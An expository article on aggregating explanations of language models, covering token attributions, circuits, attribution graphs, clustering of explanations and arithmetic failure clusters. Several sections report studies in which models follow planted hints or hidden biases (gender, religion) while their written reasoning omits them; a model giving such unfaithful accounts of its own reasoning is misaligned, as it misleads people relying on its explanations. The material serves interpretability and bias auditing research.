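# Aggregated explanations of language models: finding recurring reasoning patterns and clusters of failures

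## From explaining one output to explaining many

A language model continues text by splitting its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computing a score for every token that could come next. The computation depends on billions of numbers set during training, so reading the code does not reveal why the model gave a particular answer. Explainability research tries to find the reason, and most of it produces instance-level explanations, which cover why a model gave one output for one input. An aggregated explanation combines many of these to describe what a group of cases has in common. The group might share a reasoning pattern, which is a way of getting from question to answer that recurs across inputs. Or it might be a failure cluster, a set of wrong outputs that seem to have the same cause.

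Addition is a useful small example because anyone can check the answers. Most of the sums below come from *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), a study of how small language models add. The wrong answers illustrate errors that researchers have documented.

| Question | Correct sum | Model's answer | Last two digits, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 | 402 | 302 | 102 |
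| 246 + 155 | 401 | 301 | 101 |
| 256 + 142 | 398 | 498 | 98 |
| 312 + 245 | 557 | 3365 | 57 |
| 147 + 293 | 440 | 440 | 140 |
| 252 + 163 | 415 | 415 | 115 |
| 231 + 124 | 355 | 355 | 55 |
| 236 + 125 | 361 | 361 | 61 |

Of the four wrong answers, two are 100 too low, one is 100 too high and one, 3365, is much further off. The first three belong together because their sums are all close to the threshold for a carry. A carry reaches the hundreds column exactly when the last two digits of both numbers add up to 100 or more, and the last column shows totals of 102, 101 and 98 for these sums. The model got the borderline carries wrong and the clear ones right. The answer 3365 is 3120 + 245, with the first number shifted one column to the left, an error unrelated to carrying. A good aggregated explanation would group the three borderline sums, leave 3365 out, and state the condition under which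 the error appears.

### Attributions to input tokens

An attribution to input tokens scores each token in the prompt by how much it contributed to the output. The simplest method is removal, also called occlusion, which masks a token, runs the model again, and records how far the score of the original answer drops. Gradient methods avoid the reruns by computing a gradient, the rate at which the output score changes when an input changes slightly. A common version multiplies the numbers that represent each token by the gradient at that token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes this version in its comparison. Shapley values, from game theory, average what a token adds to the output over many subsets of the other tokens, which spreads the credit when several tokens work in combination.

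All three produce one score per token. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that scores for separate tokens cannot capture interactions between them. In 147 + 255, for example, what matters is that 4 and 5 together make nine, and a token attribution could mark both digits as important and still miss this. For some models, it could not even score the digits separately. Baeumel and colleagues point out that Llama-3 typically encodes 147 as a single token, while Mistral and Gemma split it into three.

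### Patching and circuits

Other methods examine a model's internal computation. The transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position. The numbers these layers produce on a given input are called activations.

Activation patching tests whether a component matters by replacing its activation with one from another run. For example, suppose a model correctly answers 147 + 293 with 440, and the counterfactual prompt is 147 + 233, whose answer is 380. Researchers run the model on both prompts, then run it on 147 + 293 again with one component's activation overwritten by its value from the counterfactual run. If the first digit moves from 4 towards 3, that component was passing along something about the carry. *MIB* (Mueller,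 Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, builds all its evaluations on such swaps. One argument for swaps is that the component only takes values it would really take, unlike when it is set to zero or has noise added. However, the choice of counterfactual partly defines what is being studied. If the counterfactual were 147 + 294, for example, the experiment would be about the last digit.

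A circuit is a small part of the model's computation graph that reproduces its behaviour on a set of inputs. The nodes of the graph are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges are the connections along which one component affects another. To find a circuit, researchers score every edge and keep the best ones. Patching each edge separately would give the scores directly, but it needs a run of the model per edge. Edge attribution patching estimates them all at once:

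score of an edge ≈ (counterfactual activation − original activation) × gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses a linear approximation to score every edge for a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass. The approximation fails when an edge matters but the gradient happens to be zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reduces this problem with EAP-IG, a variant that accumulates gradients along the path between the two inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual next steps, which are to average each edge's score over the whole dataset, rank the edges, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on held-out prompts.

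Circuit faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, usually the score of the correct answer minus the score of the counterfactual one. G is the full model, C is the circuit, and "empty" is the model with every component overwritten. Suppose that for 147 + 293 the full model scores the digit 4 above the digit 3 by 6 points. With everything overwritten, it scores 3 above 4 by 2 points, so m(empty) is −2. The circuit alone scores 4 above 3 by 4.4 points, so its faithfulness is (4.4 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.8. This means the circuit recovers 80% of the gap between the empty baseline and the full model, not that it gets 80% of sums right. The ratio falls below 0 if the circuit does worse than the empty baseline, and rises above 1 if the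 circuit does better than the full model, for example because it omits components that reduce the correct answer's lead. Whether a ratio above 1 is good depends on the goal, so Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two metrics, one for performance and one for resemblance to the full model.

Rai and colleagues restrict each model to tasks it performs with reasonable accuracy, on the grounds that a circuit only makes sense for behaviour the model reliably shows. The standard method is therefore much better suited to explaining correct answers, such as the model's answer to 147 + 293, than failures, such as its answer to 147 + 255.

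### Features and attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP layers do many jobs, and even single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore try to break activations down into features, which are directions or units that each respond to one recognisable property of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations at one place in the model from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. According to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), its training balances a penalty for wrong output against a penalty for using many features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

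It is unclear how much these features reflect the model and how much they reflect the tool used to find them. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons for locating the variables a model uses. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many active transcoder features in late layers closely match single neurons, while the remaining features varied more from one training run to the next. Grouping explanations by their features may therefore be unreliable, because two transcoders for the same model might yield different groups.

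Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), use transcoder features to describe how a model produced one token on one prompt. A graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. An edge's weight is the activation of the source feature times the strength of its connection to the target. To keep these effects additive, the method holds the attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information moved between positions but not why. The full graph can have millions of edges. With default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Anthropic has since released tools for making these graphs on open-weight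 models, whose parameters anyone can download.

In the companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. Such a graph describes a substitute model built from transcoder features, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence for one prompt, but they also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

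### The model's own reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Anyone can read it without special tools. But an explanation can be plausible (looking right to a reader) without being faithful (naming what actually influenced the output).

Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92 while another computed that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It gave this explanation after answering, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it. But it is hard to measure whether it does. Sun trained models to do better on particular measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness and found that the gains did not consistently transfer to other measures,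 so the measures probably capture different properties.

### Between one output and the whole model

Surveys of the field usually divide explanations into local and global. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call an explanation local if it covers an individual prediction and global if it covers the model's behaviour in general. Aggregated explanations fall between the two. For example, "sums close to a carry boundary" covers far more than one output but far less than the whole model.

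One reason to study many outputs together is that explaining the whole model directly is hard. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections between features without any prompt. These connections were often harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts, because features that are unrelated in practice still have non-zero connections. But the connections did help the researchers understand how the model adds small numbers.

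A circuit is already an aggregated explanation, because it is based on the average of edge scores computed on single prompts. Rai and colleagues observe that averaging treats every example as an instance of the same computation, a strong assumption that no step in the usual procedure checks. They propose grouping the examples first and then finding a circuit for each group.

### From single explanations to groups

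With some variation, aggregated methods go through the same steps:

1. Choose the cases.
2. Explain each one.
3. Put the explanations into a common form.
4. Measure how similar they are.
5. Group them.
6. Describe each group.
7. Test the description.

The set of cases needs to include successes as well as failures, because the choice of cases limits the rest of the analysis. Someone who saw only the four failures in the table could easily conclude that the model is bad at carrying, but the model correctly answered 236 + 125, which also requires a carry, from the units to the tens.

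Explanations of different prompts can rarely be compared directly, since the prompts have different tokens and their attribution graphs have different nodes. The usual solution is to convert each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers in which each position means the same thing for every case. Edge scores fit this form easily because the model has the same edges for every prompt. For the sums, the vector needs only one number, the total in the last column of the table. A real method would have to extract such a number from the model, which is possible, at least roughly. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, trained probes, small predictors that take activations as input, on the final layer of the model Qwen3-4B. One target was the "carry potential", the amount arriving at a column from everything to its right. For the hundreds column of a three-digit sum, that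 is the table's total divided by 100.

A distance is a number that is small for similar explanations and large for different ones. Here we can use the difference between two totals. A cluster is a set of cases that are generally closer to one another than to cases outside it. The totals 98, 101 and 102 form one cluster and 55, 57 and 61 another, while 115 and 140 are each far enough from the rest to count as a cluster of one. A silhouette score measures how well a case fits its cluster. If *a* is the case's average distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. The score is close to 1 if the case fits well, around 0 if it lies on the border between two clusters, and negative if it is nearer to another cluster. For 147 + 255, whose total is 102, *a* is 2.5 and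 *b* is 13, the distance to 115, so the score is 0.81.

That score is high, but the misaligned sum, with its total of 57, is grouped with correct answers because a number about carries contains no information about alignment. A silhouette score measures how compact the groups are in the chosen form, so a high score is not evidence that the form was right. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping of features within attribution graphs, had a similar problem. It uses silhouette scores to check that features in a group play similar roles, but features with similar inputs often pushed the output in opposite directions. Its similarity measure therefore also compares effects on the output, before spectral clustering forms the groups.

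Describing a cluster means turning it into a statement that applies to new cases. For a failure cluster, the statement names the failure mode, a condition that makes a wrong output more likely. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) give a precise rule for "close carry errors" in addition. An error counts if the first wrong digit from the left is one too large and the column to its right, including any carry into it, adds up to 9, or if the digit is one too small and that column adds up to 10. All three borderline failures in the table qualify. They tested models from 2025 on sums of up to 100 digits, asking for just the answer. This rule and a similar one for misalignment together covered 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

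A condition proposed to explain a group of failures should predict errors on cases that were not used to find it. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different pattern of carries, and gave them to Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The models made more errors on the first digit in the two sets where the tens digits add up to nine, whether or not there was a carry into the tens. They handled ordinary carries well, so the problem is not carrying in general. Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models look ahead only one digit and guess when that digit doesn't determine whether there is a carry. They calculate that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, compared with 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral without a worked example in the prompt. The match is a little less close than it looks, because the calculation treats all nineteen possible sums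 of two digits as equally likely. Nine is the most common sum, and accounting for this lowers the prediction to about 95%.

Wen and colleagues propose a different cause for much the same kind of error. They suggest that Qwen3-4B keeps a continuous estimate of the carry potential, and that noise sometimes pushes this estimate across a whole number. The two accounts predict different results for a sum like 250 + 140. The tens digits add up to nine, so a model that looks only one digit ahead can't determine whether there is a carry and would have to guess. But 50 + 40 is 90, which is further from 100 than the totals in the three borderline failures, so a model with a noisy estimate should usually get the sum right. The three borderline failures are consistent with either account, and both could be correct because they describe different models.

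## Why explanations of single cases miss shared causes

The wrong answer to 147 + 255 fits both accounts of the carry errors, so telling them apart requires a sum on which they disagree. The evidence for many shared causes likewise lies in the differences between cases. A single failure also provides no base rate, a sample may miss rare failures, and an explanation can change when regenerated. These problems are not equally serious, and some can be remedied without aggregation.

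### Influences that show only in comparison

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on multiple-choice prompts with planted biases. In one version, the question followed several worked examples whose options were ordered so that the correct answer was always (A). Models then tended to choose (A) on the new question and wrote reasoning to justify it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 never mentioned the ordering in their reasoning, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

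Even a careful reader can miss a bias in a single explanation, because the reasoning can still be good. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, give an example about oil spills. Without a planted bias, GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil reduces the nutrients available to plants, but with a bias towards another option, it reasoned that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. Either argument could seem plausible to someone who read only that one. In 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, they found biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported the answer. They also checked 1,040 responses that went along with a bias, from GPT-3.5 and two retrained versions of it. For most of the nine biases they tested, no response mentioned the bias's influence.

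They could still measure the influence by comparing how often the model chose a particular wrong option with and without the bias. In one test, they put a black square next to the correct options in the worked examples and next to a wrong option in the final question. This made GPT-3.5 choose that wrong option 52 percentage points more often.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models, a newer type trained to write long chains of thought, mention such cues significantly more often than other models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in 498 questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. But Young knew what to look for because Young had planted the hints.

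Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used an ordinary prompt with no planted hints. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of strengths. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills (85%) and age (62%), but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

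Their method turns this check into a measurement. Another model lists the concepts in a question, such as the people's genders or what each person is doing, and rewrites the question with one concept removed or swapped. The researchers sample 50 responses to each version and calculate two numbers per concept:

- The **causal effect** is the average KL divergence between the model's answers after and before the edit. KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart.
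- The **explanation-implied effect** is the share of the model's explanations that treat the concept as an influence.

Faithfulness is the correlation, across a question's concepts, between how much each concept affects the model's answers and how often the model's explanations mention it. It is high when the explanations mostly mention the concepts that affect the answers.

Fifty responses still leave a noisy estimate, so Matton and colleagues fit a Bayesian hierarchical model to the whole dataset. It assumes that concepts of the same kind, such as social identity, have effects of similar size on different questions, though perhaps in different directions. They estimate the typical size from the full dataset and use it to adjust the result for each question, so how much to trust a measurement on one question depends on the other questions. In a simple model of this type, an effect measured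 at 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks to 0.8 if effects of that kind typically have a size of 1.0, and to 0.04 if they typically have a size of 0.1.

On 30 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. This ranking is unreliable because the 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. The patterns across questions are more informative. Explanations from the two GPT models consistently cited people's behaviour and left out their identity, regardless of which had influenced the answer.

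One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks who is generally incompetent. All three models almost always chose "undetermined", and the GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, though the question was just as ambiguous. They attribute the original refusals partly to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful answers. They saw the same pattern on many other questions, and earlier work on this dataset had missed it.

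An influence as strong as gender in the nursing example is easy to see once someone swaps the gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for much weaker influences. They had seven models decide whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. For each task, they grouped the inputs by similarity, took 30 varied examples and had a language model propose attributes that might affect the decision. It saw only the inputs, so the decisions could not shape its proposals. They then generated two versions of each input, one that emphasised the attribute and one that removed or reversed it, and ran the model under study on both.

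They report an attribute as an "unverbalized bias" if it shifts decisions significantly and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. They check significance with McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the decision flipped. If an attribute makes no difference, flips from no to yes should be about as common as flips from yes to no. Because they test many attributes, they divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of attributes.

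Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In one pair with identical finances, it rejected one version, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect size and p-value across 2,500 applications imply that about 350 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. An auditor who came across one flipped pair would have learned very little, because more than a third of the flips went against the minority religion.

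Most effects were between 2 and 6 points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minority groups. Less predictably, QwQ-32B was 4 points more likely to interview applicants who spoke Spanish, for a job that didn't require it, and Gemma 3 27B was 4.4 points more likely to approve a loan application written in a formal tone. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases, and to keep them secret in half the tests. They detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly filtered out all 40 that the model stated openly. The method's main limitation is that it can only find biases that the proposing model suggests.

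Other groups have automated similar searches. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) covers the models that score outputs during training, and *BiasScope* (2026) covers models that grade other models' answers.

Comparisons can mislead too, because an edit changes the wording as well as the attribute. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed its answer to 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence, so the first figure is weak evidence of sensitivity to gender. They also revisited a study that had reported effects of patient demographics and writing style on models' treatment decisions. Compared with paraphrases that changed about as many tokens, only 5 of 120 tests were significant at a 5% threshold, and chance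 alone would produce about six. The method can detect real effects, since it found gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from biographies.

A general sensitivity to wording is less of a problem for Arcuschin and colleagues, because it should flip decisions about equally in both directions, and McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between the two. It could affect Matton and colleagues' results more, since they count change in any direction. But their edits to incidental details, such as time and place, had little effect on the answers, which gives them at least a rough baseline for the effect of rewording.

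### Failures without a base rate

A failure that someone explains by itself has no baseline at all. Suppose a model answers 550 questions and gets 50 wrong. An engineer reads the 50 failures and notices that 40 of the questions contain a negation, such as "not" or "never". Only 20 require a unit conversion. Negation looks like the main suspect until the engineer counts the successes as well:

| Property | Failures with it | Successes with it | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it |
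|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 40 of 50 | 400 of 500 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unit conversion | 20 of 50 | 25 of 500 | 44.4% | 5.9% |

Negation is common in the failures because it is common in the questions. The failure rate for questions with a negation is 40 out of 440 (about 9%), the same as the overall rate of 50 out of 550. For questions with a unit conversion, it is 20 out of 45 (about 44%).

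The same result follows from Bayes' rule. The overall odds of failure are 50 to 500, or 0.1. Unit conversions occur in 40% of failures and 5% of successes, so the odds for a question that requires one are eight times higher, at 0.8, which is a probability of 44.4%. Negations occur in 80% of each group, so the odds for a question with a negation are still 0.1.

Explaining each failure more carefully wouldn't fix this. Suppose the engineer uses a removal attribution. Deleting "not" reverses the question, so a model that understands negation should change its answer. The attribution would correctly mark "not" as important in many of the 40 failures, and in many of the 400 successes as well. This helps explain why the model gave an answer, but not why the answer was wrong.

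Counting can also miss causes or misidentify them. Equal failure rates mean that negation makes no difference on average, but it could still cause some failures and prevent as many others. Questions with unit conversions might fail more often because they are longer or involve larger numbers, rather than because of the conversion itself. To check, the engineer could do the conversions in advance and ask the questions again. Even if conversions do cause failures, two or three of the 20 failures with conversions would have happened anyway at the background rate of 5.9%, and the other 30 failures don't involve a conversion.

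### Failures too rare to find by reading

Suppose that a particular failure occurs in 0.5% of cases, independently of one another. The probability that a sample of 100 cases contains none is 0.995 to the power of 100, or 0.606, so the chance of seeing at least one is 39%. One example is rarely enough to identify a pattern, though. The probabilities of exactly one and exactly two are 0.304 and 0.076, which leaves this for three or more:

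1 − 0.606 − 0.304 − 0.076 = 0.014

Someone who reads 100 cases has a 1.4% chance of seeing the failure at least three times. For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 1,260 cases.

Reading only the wrong answers helps. If the model fails in 9.1% of cases, as in the example above, the rare failure makes up about one in 18 wrong answers, so reading about 110 of them would be enough. But this requires an answer key, which the loan decisions didn't have, and neither decision in a flipped pair is obviously wrong.

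This argument is weaker now that language models can do the reading, since 1,260 cases is not many for a model. But if the model explains each case separately, somebody still has to notice that three of the 1,260 explanations match. There are about 790,000 pairs of explanations, and only three of those pairs match. The difficulty therefore moves to grouping the explanations, where a poor measure of similarity could easily hide the match.

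### Explanations that change between readings

Language models usually sample their output, so the same prompt can produce different reasoning each time. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* that this variance makes it hard to isolate an intervention's effect. They avoid this problem by holding one response fixed and comparing the model's predictions for that text under two prompts.

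Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much sampling affects whether a model mentions a hint. They gave three small models questions with a planted hint, sampled 128 responses per question and kept those where the model switched to the hinted answer. They then calculated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of *k* such responses mentions the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, faithful@16 was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4b-it but below 0.5 for the other two models.

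Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many chains of thought that omit a hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful, and they found that a chain of thought can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. These findings are a reasonable objection to treating every omission as a misrepresentation. But faithful@16, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentions the hint, can be high even when few responses mention it. If each response mentions the hint independently with probability *p*, faithful@16 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16, which is about 0.9 when *p* is only 13%. Someone who read a single response would then find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

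With that kind of hint, generating more responses to the same question would be enough to find the influence. But when the hint was a black square or a piece of metadata, faithful@k hardly rose with *k*, so reading more responses adds little, and finding the influence still requires a comparison with an unhinted prompt.

Measurements of faithfulness also depend on the method used. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Explanations based on a model's internals can vary too, since a circuit can change when someone rephrases the prompt. Even after pooling information across questions, Matton and colleagues could conclude little about any single question. For a medical question on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet never mentioned the most influential concept, the faithfulness estimate was −0.27, with a 90% interval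 from −0.75 to 0.22.

This problem is the weakest of the four reasons to aggregate across inputs, because much of the noise comes from sampling, and repeating the same case reduces it. But repetition can't show whether other cases work the same way.

### What close study of one case can reveal

However, close study of one case can uncover a mechanism that nobody would guess from failure rates. Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel pathways that a model uses to compute 36 + 59, which a table of right and wrong answers would hardly have suggested.

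*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure by Gemma-3-27B. Someone had asked the model to explain an animation script with a function called `randomNum`, whose parameters were named `max` and `min`. The code multiplies a random number by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a value from 2 to 11. The model misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the researchers' investigating agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model misstated the range in only 1 of 30. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

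Counting failures by topic or length would probably never have revealed that explanation. Studying individual cases is a good way to find categories to count. Without studying them, the engineer with 550 questions might not have thought of counting unit conversions.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of a model's activations help predict its behaviour. They gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, the transcript of a conversation and asked whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the three tools they tried, which included sparse autoencoders, improved its predictions. The tools' output usually covered both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. One tool's output explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. This doesn't count against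 the addition result, because the researchers excluded tools that intervene on the model, and Lindsey and colleagues relied on interventions to test their graphs.

The randomNum study also drew on more than a single case. To find behaviours to investigate, Karvonen and colleagues ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, with 30 responses to each. Each investigation then compared 5 to 15 edited versions of the prompt. For their evaluation set, they discarded behaviours without a coherent cause, such as a story's protagonist changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit, so we can't infer from their successes how many behaviours have a neat explanation.

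The reply is right about where hypotheses can come from, but it doesn't show how widely they apply. Misleading parameter names explain why Gemma-3-27B got this script wrong, but they might account for a large share of its coding errors or almost none. The model might handle most functions with misleading names correctly. To find out, researchers would need its descriptions of many other functions, with and without misleading names, including functions it described correctly.

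## Combining input attributions across a dataset

Token attributions are among the easiest explanations to produce in bulk, because the same procedure runs on any input. Researchers could, for example, compute attributions for thousands of functions and count how often parameter names influence Gemma-3-27B's descriptions of the code. They would then have to combine the scores, and every way of combining them loses some information.

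### Averaging the scores

The simplest summary of a word's influence is its mean score, (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n, where aᵢ is the word's attribution in case i. The mean absolute score, (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) / n, ignores the direction of the effect. Suppose a model labels reviews as positive or negative, and half of the reviews are about films and half about cars. "Unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about steering, so the scores might look like this:

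| Word | Score in film reviews | Score in car reviews | Mean | Mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unpredictable | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| excellent | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Unpredictable" looks as irrelevant as "the" when its scores are averaged. Its mean absolute score shows that the word has an effect, but makes it look just like "excellent", so the two groups are still hidden. Reporting both numbers would show that the word pushes strongly in both directions, but not that the direction depends on the topic, because the numbers would be the same if the sign varied at random from one review to the next. Averaged circuit scores have the same weakness.

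*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes an image-classifying neural network that recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. On average across all the ships, the centre of the image was the most relevant region, which probably reflects how people photograph ships more than how the network recognises them.

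Averages over text also pick up noise. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) ranks the terms that matter most to a classifier across a collection of documents, with spam detection as an example. It uses a probabilistic model to separate important words from irrelevant occurrences. A full ranking also takes a lot of computation because it requires an explanation for every token of every document.

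Scores for single features can also miss features that matter only in combination. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, therefore score sets of features. For a given input, the relevance of a set is the probability that the classifier gives the same label to a random input that matches on those features. The average over all inputs is the set's global relevance. If the labels are +1 and −1, then

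1 − global relevance = (1 − W) / 2

where W is the mean square of the average label once the chosen features are known. Take a classifier that decides whether the sum of two random whole numbers is even. If we know only one number's last digit, the average label is 0, so W is 0 and the relevance is 50%, the same as if we knew nothing. If we know both last digits, W is 1 and the relevance is 100%. A greedy search that adds one feature at a time would give up immediately, because neither digit helps by itself.

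Koriche and Bounia's algorithm estimates these joint effects directly. On an artificial task with one helpful feature and a group of features that matter only together, it found the best set in all 40 runs, while the greedy search got stuck on the single helpful feature in 28 of 30. The advantage was small on nine real classification tasks. The algorithm found the exact optimum in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy search in 211, but even the worst greedy result was within 0.018 of the optimum. Those tasks had at most 20 features, each reduced to a yes-or-no test. The method also assumes that features are independent, but the words in a sentence depend on one another.

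### Choosing representative cases

Researchers can show people a few well-chosen cases with their explanations instead of averaging. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced SP-LIME for this purpose. It builds on LIME, the paper's method for explaining one prediction. LIME deletes random sets of words from a text, runs the classifier on each variant, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The linear model can use only a limited number of words, and its coefficients are the attributions.

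SP-LIME puts the absolute attributions into a matrix W, with a row for each text and a column for each word. The importance of word *j* is the square root of its column total:

I_j = √(W_1j + W_2j + … + W_nj)

The coverage of a set of texts is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME looks for the set with the highest coverage, within a budget of how many texts people are willing to read. Suppose the budget is two texts, and a classifier has marked four emails as spam. If every attribution is 1, the word "free" has an importance of √3, or about 1.73, because it appears in three explanations.

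| Email | Words in the explanation | Coverage by itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | free, prize | 3.15 |
| B | free, prize, winner | 4.56 |
| C | free, winner | 3.15 |
| D | invoice, urgent | 2.00 |

SP-LIME first picks B. A and C would then add nothing, so it picks D, although D has the lowest coverage by itself. This greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

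The importance formula affects which words count as important. *NormLime* (2019) describes SP-LIME as using the square root of the summed squared attributions. A word with one attribution of 0.9 and a word with nine attributions of 0.1 are equally important under the original formula, but the squared version gives them importances of 0.9 and 0.3. *NormLime* proposes a measure based on how large each attribution is relative to the others in the same explanation.

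Both formulas ignore the sign, so coverage, like the mean absolute score, doesn't distinguish positive from negative attributions. Once the set contains a film review with "unpredictable" in its explanation, a car review adds no coverage for the same word, and readers may see only one of the word's two roles. SP-LIME also doesn't assign the remaining cases to the chosen ones, so readers can't tell how many cases each example represents.

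Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with two classifiers that separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. It relied partly on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost exclusively in the atheism posts. The other, trained on cleaned data, did worse on the posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers compared the classifiers' explanations and guessed which one would do better in the real world. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that 75% guessed correctly when the cases were chosen at random, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that SP-LIME's choice of cases improved this considerably. But the test suited SP-LIME, because the bad features were common and coverage favours common features.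 SP-LIME would be less likely to select a case that illustrates a rare failure.

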